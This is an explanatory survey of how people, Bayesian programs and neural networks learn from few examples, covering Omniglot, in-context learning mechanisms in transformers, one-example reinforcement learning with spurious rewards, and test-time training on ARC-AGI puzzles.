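Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) combines a learned prior with much built-in structure. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015) on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Each hypothesis is a short program for drawing a character. The researchers built in the facts that a character consists of strokes, that a stroke lasts from when the pen touches the paper until it lifts, and that a new stroke may begin at the start of an earlier one, at its end, somewhere along it or independently. They also built in some unsteadiness of the hand. BPL used images and recordings of pen movements from 30 alphabets to learn the rest, including which small movements are common, which tend to follow each other and how much two drawings of one character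 usually differ.

In the one-shot test, BPL received one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. BPL searched for the drawing programs that best explained the image, adjusted them to fit each of the 20 candidates, and chose the candidate that was most probable given the example. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, and people were wrong 4.5% of the time. The participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so this doesn't show that BPL is better than people. A convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images, was wrong 13.5% of the time. A Siamese network, which compares pairs of images and was designed for this kind of task, was wrong 8.0% of the time.

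Removing parts of BPL showed that it needed both the built-in structure and the learned prior. When Lake and colleagues allowed only one stroke per character, errors rose to 14.0%. When they disrupted what BPL had learned about variation between drawings of the same character, errors rose to 11.0%. BPL could also draw new versions of a character after seeing it once, and judges comparing these with people's drawings correctly identified the machine's only 52% of the time.

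Neural networks soon reported lower error rates, but mostly on easier versions of the test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, noted that many researchers mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and trained on more characters, including rotated copies. Prototypical networks, a popular meta-learning method, made 4.0% errors under those conditions and 13.7% on the original test. The gap widened when the systems had only five alphabets to learn from, which is closer to most people's experience. The researchers tried two different sets of five:

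| System | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% |

More background data can make up for missing structure. One later network reached a 1.5% error rate on characters from a single alphabet, but its training data included rotated copies and distorted images. Other researchers have tried to use less background data. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning*, a 2023 paper, reached 92.25% accuracy on a 20-way one-shot test by splitting characters into strokes and measuring how far apart the curves were. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a system that uses no background alphabets, and calls the system's classification good but not excellent. The paper disputes the view of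 Lake and colleagues that such tasks require prior knowledge. But a system's way of describing shapes is an inductive bias even if the system has never seen another alphabet.

The knowledge that makes BPL efficient with characters is of little use elsewhere. Arriaga et al. (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning* that BPL can't be applied directly to solid objects under realistic lighting. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a system that teaches concepts to robots, where a specialised programming language makes learning more efficient but less flexible.

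### What a wrong prior costs

If the prior favours the wrong rule, the learner needs extra examples to recover. Suppose the program in the number game accepts multiples of four, of which there are 25, and a player considers "even numbers" a thousand times more probable. Each random example is twice as likely under the true rule (1/25 against 1/50), so it halves the odds against that rule. After five examples the odds are still about 31 to 1 against. After ten they are roughly even, since 2^10 is 1,024, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Fewer examples are needed when each one is more informative. If the true rule were powers of two, each example would shift the odds by a factor of 8.3, and four would be enough to overcome the same prior.

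A rule with a prior of zero, by contrast, stays at zero whatever the examples, and the player may get no warning that anything is wrong. Suppose the true rule is "multiples of four", but the player considers only "even numbers" and "all numbers up to 100", and thinks them equally probable. Each example favours even numbers by 2 to 1. After ten examples the odds for even numbers are more than 1,000 to 1, but they compare only the two rules on the player's list. The player confidently expects the program to accept 6, which it will reject.

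Accepted numbers also expose some wrong guesses but not others. A player who wrongly guesses "powers of two" has to drop that rule as soon as the program shows 12. No accepted number will contradict a player who wrongly guesses "even numbers", because every multiple of four is even. The quickest way to find that mistake is to ask about 6, which is even but not a multiple of four.

A cautious learner could avoid zero probabilities by reserving some probability for unusual rules, but with so many of them, each gets very little. If a billion unusual rules share 1% of the prior equally, each starts at one in a hundred billion. If one of them is true, and each example doubles its odds against a rule that started with the other 99%, it would need 37 examples to overtake that rule.

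## How language models learn from examples in the prompt

A language model's weights stay fixed during in-context learning, so anything it learns from the examples must be in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two attention operations in a row are enough for a simple kind of one-shot learning.

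### Copying what came next last time

If a story mentions a character called Mira Tolland and the name Mira appears again some pages later, a language model will usually predict "Tolland" as the next word, even if the full name never appears in its pretraining text. Researchers attribute this to induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022.

A transformer holds a list of numbers for every token and updates these lists layer by layer. An attention head is a component of a layer that compares the current token's numbers with those of earlier tokens and brings over information from the ones that match best. If each name is a single token, the copying takes three steps:

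1. In an early layer, one head adds to each token a record of the token just before it. The numbers for "Tolland" now include the fact that "Mira" preceded it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the new "Mira" and searches for an earlier token whose record contains "Mira". It finds "Tolland".
3. The head copies "Tolland" to the current position, which makes it more probable as the next token.

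The search uses the record from the early layer, so a network with only one layer can't search this way. The method works for pairs of tokens that have never occurred together before, because it depends only on a match within the prompt.

The same steps can classify things if the head matches similar words, not just identical ones. Given "salmon: fish, heron: bird, trout:", a head that matches trout to salmon would copy "fish". But copying can only return what is already in the prompt. A model needs another mechanism to swap the first and last items of a list it has never seen. A 2026 review, *Everything Is Prediction*, therefore attributes only part of in-context learning to induction heads.

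### Inferring which task the prompt contains

The prompt "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Turkey:" could come from a list of capitals, which would continue with Ankara, or from a list of largest cities, which would continue with Istanbul. Suppose 1,000 documents in the pretraining text began this way and 900 were lists of capitals. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the actual next token as probable as possible, so the best prediction for these documents would give Ankara a probability of 90%.

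Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the two examples fit both tasks and leave the prior of 0.9 for capitals unchanged. A model can therefore make Bayesian predictions although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning works like this in general. If z stands for the hidden task or topic behind a text, then

P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(next token | prompt, z) × P(z | prompt)

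where the sum covers all the tasks the model acquired in pretraining. Each further example shifts the posterior P(z | prompt). If "Australia: Sydney" came next, it would all but rule out capitals.

On this account, the examples identify a skill the model already has, which is one of the two extremes Brown and colleagues described for GPT-3. The counting argument is exact only for prompts that occur in the pretraining text. For any other prompt, the prediction depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't determine.

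### Running a learning algorithm

A different line of research trains small transformers on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence consists of inputs and outputs of a new function, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and the network learns to predict each output from the pairs before it. According to the summary of early results in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023), Garg and colleagues found in 2022 that a transformer trained on linear functions predicts new linear functions about as well as the best standard methods. Similar training worked for decision trees and small neural networks. Since the test functions were new, the network must have computed something from the examples rather than looked up a memorised function.

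It might be gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks in the first place. Take a linear rule in which the output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by an unknown weight. (These weights belong to the task and are separate from the network's own.) Starting with all the task's weights at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error sets them to

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

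where η is the step size and yᵢ is the output for input xᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The dot product xᵢ·x measures how well an earlier input matches the new one. The formula multiplies each earlier output by this match and adds the results, and a simplified attention head does the same calculation. For example, if (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 5, a step with η = 1 predicts 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11 for the input (2, 1), which is right if the rule is linear. One step is enough here because the dot product of the two earlier inputs is zero. Other inputs need more steps, which further layers can perform.

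*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, another review from 2026, reports that von Oswald and colleagues found procedures resembling refined versions of gradient descent inside trained transformers. It presents this finding as compatible with the Bayesian account. An algorithm describes how the network computes its prediction, while the Bayesian account describes which prediction is best given the training tasks. Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithms in transformers come closer to the Bayesian answer as the networks get larger.

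### Tests that models fail

Researchers can also test the Bayesian account on real language models without knowing the model's prior. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner must give the same answer for any order. Its forecasts must also be consistent over time. Suppose a model has seen some flips of a bent coin and puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 0.6. It will raise its forecast for the following flip to 0.7 if the next flip is heads, and lower it to 0.5 if it is tails. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. For a Bayesian learner, the average must be 0.6, because nothing distinguishes one future flip from the other. Mathematicians call this requirement the martingale property.

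Falck and colleagues built a test on this property in 2024. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models only partly pass such tests, and the order of the examples in a prompt affects their answers. These results rule out exact Bayesian inference over interchangeable examples, but not every Bayesian account. The order of sentences in ordinary text carries information, so a model trained on such text may reasonably give more weight to what came last.

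### Twenty unknown weights

The effect of a learner's prior on how many examples it needs is easiest to see in a problem with an exact solution. If the output is a weighted sum of 20 input numbers, with no noise, each example gives one linear equation in 20 unknowns, so a learner that allows any weights needs 20 examples. If the weights and inputs all come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the learner's expected squared error starts at 20 and falls by one with each example, reaching zero at the twentieth.

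Another learner considers only 64 fixed sets of weights. It calculates the output each set would give for the first input and compares it with the actual output. If the true weights are among the 64, usually only one set matches, so a single example is enough to identify them. If they are not, the learner picks the set that comes closest on that input. Its expected squared error on new inputs is then about 38, compared with 19 for the learner that allows any weights and has seen the same example. Always answering zero would give a lower error than 38, and no number of further examples can bring this learner's error to zero.

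A useful assumption can also lie between these two. Suppose the learner knows that only two of the 20 weights are nonzero, but not which two. There are 190 possible pairs. Any pair can fit two examples, but a third example normally rules out every pair except the right one.

| What the learner assumes | Examples needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is linear | 20 | The rule is not linear |
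| Only two weights differ from zero | 3 | Three or more weights differ from zero |
| The weights are one of 64 known sets | Usually 1 | The weights are any others |

A transformer has none of these assumptions built in. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied which one it acquires when trained on a limited number of tasks (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). Their version of the regression problem had eight weights, up to 16 examples and some noise in the outputs. They drew a fixed collection of tasks, trained a transformer on about 128 million sequences from it, and compared the network with two ideal learners.

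One ideal learner knows the collection and averages over it. It weights each training task by

exp(−(total squared error on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in this experiment. A task whose total squared error is larger by 1 therefore counts about seven times less. The other ideal learner uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that allows for noise, and it is optimal when any weights are possible.

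With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the learner that knows the collection. It was nearly perfect on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found the turning point between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Further training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the learner that knows the collection if there were fewer tasks than this, and closer to ridge regression if there were more, even though it never saw a task from outside the collection.

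This departs from Bayes in a different way. A Bayesian with the right prior would have kept to the collection of training tasks, whereas the network made slightly worse predictions on those tasks than it could have but was able to solve new ones. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, lowered the turning point, while more layers or longer lists of numbers per token raised it. The network seems to memorise tasks while it has the capacity and to use the general method when there are too many. That would be a helpful inductive bias of the network itself, much like the breadth that Kemp and colleagues' model needed to learn that bags of marbles are uniform. The figure of 2^14 doesn't apply to language models, because it changes with the number of unknown weights and the size of the network, and nobody knows how to count the tasks in a body of text.

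### Outside the training mixture

The new tasks in that experiment were still linear rules with eight weights. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested functions of another kind. They trained one transformer on a mixture of two families, linear functions with 20 nonzero weights and linear functions with only two. After 16 examples, it predicted each family about as well as a network trained on that family alone. So it had learned to tell from the examples which family they came from. Networks trained on only one family did badly on the other.

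The researchers then trained a network on straight lines and sine waves, and it continued either one well. When the examples came from a line and a sine wave added together, it failed, although each part was familiar. If one part dominated, the network predicted roughly as if the other weren't there. If both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and didn't match even the examples it had been given. It had similar trouble with sine waves whose frequencies were much higher or lower than those common in training.

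A person who saw the curve might well think of "a wave on a slope". That hypothesis wasn't among those the network had learned, and a handful of examples didn't add it. The network failed much like the number-game player who gave the true rule a prior of zero, but its predictions were erratic rather than falsely confident. The experiment shows that a transformer which has learned two families of functions doesn't automatically learn to combine them. It doesn't show that a large language model would fail on the same sum, because this network had only 9.5 million parameters and was trained on only two families of curves.

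### Building the prior on purpose

If training data supplies the prior, researchers can choose a prior and generate the data from it. Systems made this way are called prior-fitted networks. A program draws a random rule from the chosen prior, generates a dataset with it, hides some of the answers and trains a transformer to predict them. It repeats this millions of times, with a new rule each time. The network comes to approximate the Bayesian prediction under the chosen prior, by the counting argument above. Given real data, it predicts the missing answers in one pass, without changing its weights.

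TabPFN, the best-known system of this kind, works on tables. The user supplies rows with known answers, such as patients with a diagnosis, and rows without one, and the network predicts the missing answers. Hollmann and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for small classification problems and published a more general version in *Nature* in January 2025. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers on the output of random computer programs to approximate Solomonoff's prior.

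Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, applied this method to text. They trained their Prior-Fitted Language Model, which has about 300 million parameters, on 150 billion bytes, none of them from a real language. Each training sequence came from a new random machine with 8 to 32 internal variables. At each step, the machine updates its variables and then outputs one byte. A variable's new value depends on a few of the others, through a randomly chosen equation with a little noise. Some variables change only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates long-range patterns, as in natural text.

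The researchers then gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages and measured its prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes gives an error of eight bits. After a million bytes of context, the model's error had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Some of the difference between languages comes from the encoding, since an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three. The model also did better than gzip and PPMd, two general compression programs, on all six other kinds of data they tried. On source code it scored 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for PPMd. On a bacterial genome it scored 1.94, only slightly below the two bits that are enough to encode any of four letters.

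These results are striking for a model trained without any words, but a million bytes is about 200,000 English words, and even after that many the model predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. It learned to compare numbers just as slowly. After 8,192 examples with pairs of three-digit numbers, it picked the larger number 97% of the time if one was half the other, but only 68% of the time if they differed by a fifteenth. An adult would understand the task after two or three examples. A prior broad enough to cover speech, music and Hindi leaves the model with many hypotheses to eliminate.

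The prior contained some information about real text, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random machines by how well the resulting model handled natural language. The prior also has gaps, since the model predicted the binary digits of π no better than a coin toss, even after a million digits. Solomonoff's ideal method would make only a limited number of mistakes on this sequence, because a short program generates it.

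### When more examples stop helping

On average, an extra example can't worsen the predictions of an ideal Bayesian learner with the right prior. This isn't true of language models. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 693 short functions from programming exercises, showing them between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs for each function. The models then had to give the output for a new input, usually a slightly harder one. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, got just under 70% right.

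Most models' accuracy stopped rising by 256 examples. On 300 functions where more examples should have helped most, GPT-4o scored 52% with 16 examples, 57% with 64, 57% with 256 and 55% with 1,024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 59% to 62% and then down to 56%. Almost all the prompts with 1,024 examples fitted in the context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the decline.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the models used the additional examples by comparing prompts containing many different examples with equally long prompts that repeated the same 16. Different examples helped more than repeated ones, so most models did gather information from them, but the advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. The researchers concluded that a large number of examples distracts a model. Most models did worse when asked to write out their reasoning before answering, and the drop grew with the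 number of examples. Wrong examples did little damage as long as they made up less than an eighth of the total. The models date from 2024, before most of the progress in reasoning models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

A model may also extract the right structure from a prompt and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave models the sequence of words visited on a random walk around it. In four models with public weights, the researchers could track the internal numbers for each word. As the walk went on, the numbers for words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until their pattern reflected the layout of the grid.

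The researchers then added a few examples of a rule such as "go two squares down", written only as pairs of words, and asked for the next pair. On a four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time, and on larger grids they mostly did worse. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on the small grid, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The models could usually continue the walk, but an induction head might be enough for that, because any word that followed the current word earlier in the prompt is a valid next step, and finding one takes no knowledge of the grid.

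Reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, did better, with some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed when the words lay on a grid. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they were told the layout. Lepori and colleagues couldn't inspect the internal numbers of these models, so they asked the Gemini models to describe what had generated the walk. The answers often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size, which suggests that the models had trouble finding the layout as well as using it.

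### Updating over five rounds

People who use a language model as an assistant rarely give it a list of examples. More often, the model has to work out what they want from a series of choices they make. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. Travellers can strongly or weakly prefer high or low values of departure time, duration, number of stops and price, or have no preference about some of them, which makes 624 possible travellers.

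An exact Bayesian program that starts with all 624 possible travellers equally probable picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It can't reach 100%, because five choices among three flights have only 3^5 = 243 possible outcomes, too few to tell 624 travellers apart. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%. Some larger models did better than people, but most of the models improved little after the first round, and giving them 30 rounds didn't help much.

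Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on sample conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended what the Bayesian program would have guessed, including its mistakes. Gemma's accuracy in the final round rose to 61% after training on the correct answers and to 76% after training on the Bayesian guesses. After fine-tuning, the weights stayed fixed, and the model adapted to each new traveller through the prompt alone.

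Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, even though the guesses were sometimes wrong, because they depend only on information the model has also seen. In the first round, nobody can know what the traveller wants, so the correct answer is partly random given that information. With unlimited training data, this randomness should average out, and both kinds of training should lead to the same predictions. With 31,200 recommendations per model, it apparently didn't average out.

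The skill carried over to other tasks. After Bayesian teaching about flights, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% on a simulated shopping site with real products. When the travellers were real people, models that hadn't been fine-tuned started out well, apparently because they had learned in pretraining that most people prefer cheaper flights. But only the fine-tuned models improved as they saw more of a person's choices. Those fine-tuned on Bayesian guesses outperformed the Bayesian program with human travellers. The program rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with a choice, so one careless choice can permanently eliminate the correct set.

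A model that makes the same recommendations as a Bayesian program might still arrive at them differently. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the fine-tuned versions of Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program in 84% of cases, and the version trained on correct answers in 69%. Neither was noticeably sensitive to the order of the earlier rounds, unlike language models in general. When the version trained on Bayesian guesses disagreed with the program, it mostly favoured the program's second choice, as expected from a learner with slightly inaccurate beliefs.

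Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple linear readouts, to recover the probabilities of the traveller's preferences from the model's internal numbers. The probes worked from the middle layers onwards in both fine-tuned versions, and worked better in the one trained on Bayesian guesses. They did not work in the original model. The version trained on correct answers contained more information about the traveller than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers replaced its internal estimates of the preferences with those from the Bayesian-trained version, its recommendations improved but were still worse than that version's.

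## What training on one or a few examples changes in a model

A network with billions of weights can fit three training examples in countless ways. What it learns from them depends on which functions training tends to produce and on what the model had already learned.

### Why networks prefer simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency on a larger version of the oatmeal problem, with seven yes-or-no features instead of three. Seven features make 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights, recorded its output for every input, and repeated this 100 million times. This measured the network's prior, which is how often it computes each function before any training. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity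 rose.

"Simple" here means that the list of 128 outputs compresses well. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Mingard and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through the list. A list of zeros is very simple, and a list of coin tosses is usually complex.

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. The networks did far better than chance when the true function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. To check that the simplicity bias was responsible, they weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The resulting networks still fitted all 64 training examples but made many more mistakes on simple functions.

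The bias has to be strong because there are so many complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so there are about 2^50 times as many with a complexity of 100 bits as with 50. A learner that assigned each of the simpler ones a probability a million times higher would still nearly always end up with a complex one. In the ordinary network, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows. In the weakened network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this didn't outweigh the number of complex ones.

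Does this call for a new theory of learning? Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it doesn't, and reproduces much of the behaviour with polynomials. His learner fits a curve with terms up to a high power of x by minimising

error on the examples + Σ γ^j wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on x and 32,768 on x^15. If the data lie on a line, the penalty steers the learner towards a straight line, although many wilder curves also fit. If later data bend, the curve can bend too. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, because it makes some hypotheses less probable without giving any a prior of zero. In his tests, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data.

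For neural networks, Wilson uses the same error bound as Goldblum and colleagues, with a prior that halves for every extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description. Under this prior, a trained network is simple if it compresses to a small file. A simple network that also fits a large dataset will predict well, however many weights it has.

This bound is a good explanation of why large networks don't simply memorise large datasets, but it is little use for small ones. With three examples and a 5% chance of failure, it allows an error rate of up to 71%, even for a single hypothesis fixed in advance. It also doesn't explain why training finds a compressible network. Mingard and colleagues' measurements bear on that question, but directly only for small networks trained from random weights. In a pretrained model, the easiest change may be one that brings out something the model can already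 do.

### Two million attempts at one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a single problem, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had built for mathematics. The problem was to find the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail, given the pressure in another case and the rule that pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed.

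As with DeepSeek-R1, the model earned rewards for correct final answers. It made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each step, and another term in the training objective encouraged varied output. Over 2,000 steps the model made about two million attempts, so using a single example did not reduce the computation. A geometry problem worked slightly better than the sail problem and raised the score to 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems. Most of the other problems the researchers tried raised the score by around 30 points. The weakest results came from one problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard for the model.

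The model learned to solve the sail problem almost every time within 100 training steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. Late in training, its solutions to the sail problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct working mixed in, while its solutions to the test problems stayed readable and mostly correct.

The sail problem probably taught the model little mathematics. Before training, the model could usually do everything except the last step, a cube root. It gave the correct answer, 12.7, in 58% of attempts and the answer key's slightly wrong 12.8 in 6.3%. Given how often the model already produced 12.8, the key supplied about four bits of information, or log₂(1/0.063). Wang and colleagues also concluded that the example added almost no knowledge and that the base model could already reason well.

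Wang and colleagues' controls show that much of the gain came from better-formatted responses. Before training, only 60% of the model's responses put a final answer in the required box, and about 40% trailed off into repetition. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised the score to 65.4%. This achieved 80% of the full gain, leaving about seven points that format doesn't explain. Putting the sail problem in the prompt, with a solution the model had written, gave 59.0% without any training. Training with an answer key of 929725, a number the model had practically no chance of producing, still gave 64.4%, probably because the training term that encourages variety helped to break the repetition. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each run at the training step where it did best on the test benchmarks.

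### Rewards that carry no information

A team that included Yiping Wang, the first author of the sail study, soon tested how little the reward mattered. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Its score on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training and rose by the following amounts:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
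| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to one problem, used alone | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability already. The same rewards and training on one problem both mostly failed with two other families of models, Llama and OLMo. Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of this when training on the sail problem raised a small Llama model's score only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

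After training, the Qwen model wrote solutions as Python code more often, in over 90% of answers instead of 65%, though it couldn't run the code. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The score rose by more than that, so something else must also have improved.

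Random rewards can still change a model in a consistent direction. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current value. Random rewards push every token up as often as down, and for a rare token the limit restrains both pushes equally. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so the limit restrains only the downward pushes. The token therefore tends to become even more common, and training on random rewards strengthens whatever the model already does most.

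*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, considers the matter open. It reports that some researchers think the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for a Llama model. Contamination would also fit the finding that gains from uninformative rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after all the models' training data ended. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further, proposing that such training makes the model retrieve memorised answers. Other researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too weak to explain the gains, and report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

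Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a simpler objection, that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few examples before anyone credits it with better reasoning. It did so only narrowly in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the 7B model scored 75.4% on MATH-500 with the sail problem in its prompt and 79.2% after training on that problem.

Work from 2026, mostly on ordinary reinforcement learning with many problems, suggests that "already there" is too crude a description. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model with its trained version on 120 competition problems. The base model got 10.0% right and the trained version 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the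 score to 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised it to 13.2%. So the base model could carry out most of the reasoning but made poor choices at a few points. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" didn't reproduce the gain from better choices, so the trained model had learned something about when to make them.

Longer training may add more than short training does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mainly fixed the format, while 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the format didn't count. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were practically inactive early in training and active by the end. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that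 models learn to combine simple steps into solutions they could not produce before. These findings don't make it likely that one sail problem taught a model algebra. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one mathematics problem can improve reasoning in distant subjects more than thousands of examples do. This is easier to explain if the problem brings out a general way of working than if it teaches content.

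### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training uses a task's examples more directly, by updating the model's weights on them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied it to the ARC-AGI puzzles in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs of grids. If we hide the output of one pair and treat the other two as examples, we have a practice puzzle with a known answer. Three choices of hidden output and two orders for the remaining pairs make six practice puzzles. Rotating and reflecting all the grids of a puzzle together gives eight versions of each practice puzzle, or 48 in all. If the puzzle uses four of the ten colours, each version can be coloured in 5,040 ways, which brings the total to about 240,000.

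These puzzles add the assumption that a rotated or recoloured puzzle is still valid, but no new observations of the rule. Training on them teaches the model to ignore the particular colours and directions in the three pairs. For each test puzzle, Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate small set of additional weights on a sample of these practice puzzles. They then had the model solve several transformed versions of the test puzzle, undid the transformations in its answers, and chose the output by a vote among them. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter language model that they had first fine-tuned on similar puzzles solved 53% of the public evaluation set. In their comparisons, test-time training multiplied accuracy by up to six. On a collection of language tasks with ten examples each, it raised accuracy from 50.5% with ordinary prompting to 57.8%.

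Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, a network that starts with random weights instead of a pretrained language model. It trains on a single puzzle, including the test input but not its answer. It searches for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids and takes the missing output from that description, so it relies almost entirely on a simplicity prior. However, Liao and Gu designed the network to treat colours and directions as interchangeable by default, and gave it operations suited to grids.

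Sapient Intelligence's *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) trains on many puzzles at once and refines its answer over repeated passes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well, so the hierarchical design mattered little. The model scored 31% when trained only on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, compared with 41% when trained on all the data. Most of its performance therefore came from fitting the puzzles it was tested on, as in test-time training.

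A model from September 2026 did much better. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the technology company Cognizant describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that it trained from scratch in a few hours on one graphics processor. The model's vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for structure, and each token is encoded with its row and column. Learning to predict four tokens at a time instead of one raised the score from about 70% to 76%. The system also discards candidate answers that violate relations shared by all the examples, such as a constant ratio between input and output size.

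| System | Parameters | Main assumptions | Public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 8 billion | Whatever pretraining supplied; rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles are valid | 53% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The shortest description is right; colours and directions are interchangeable | 20% |
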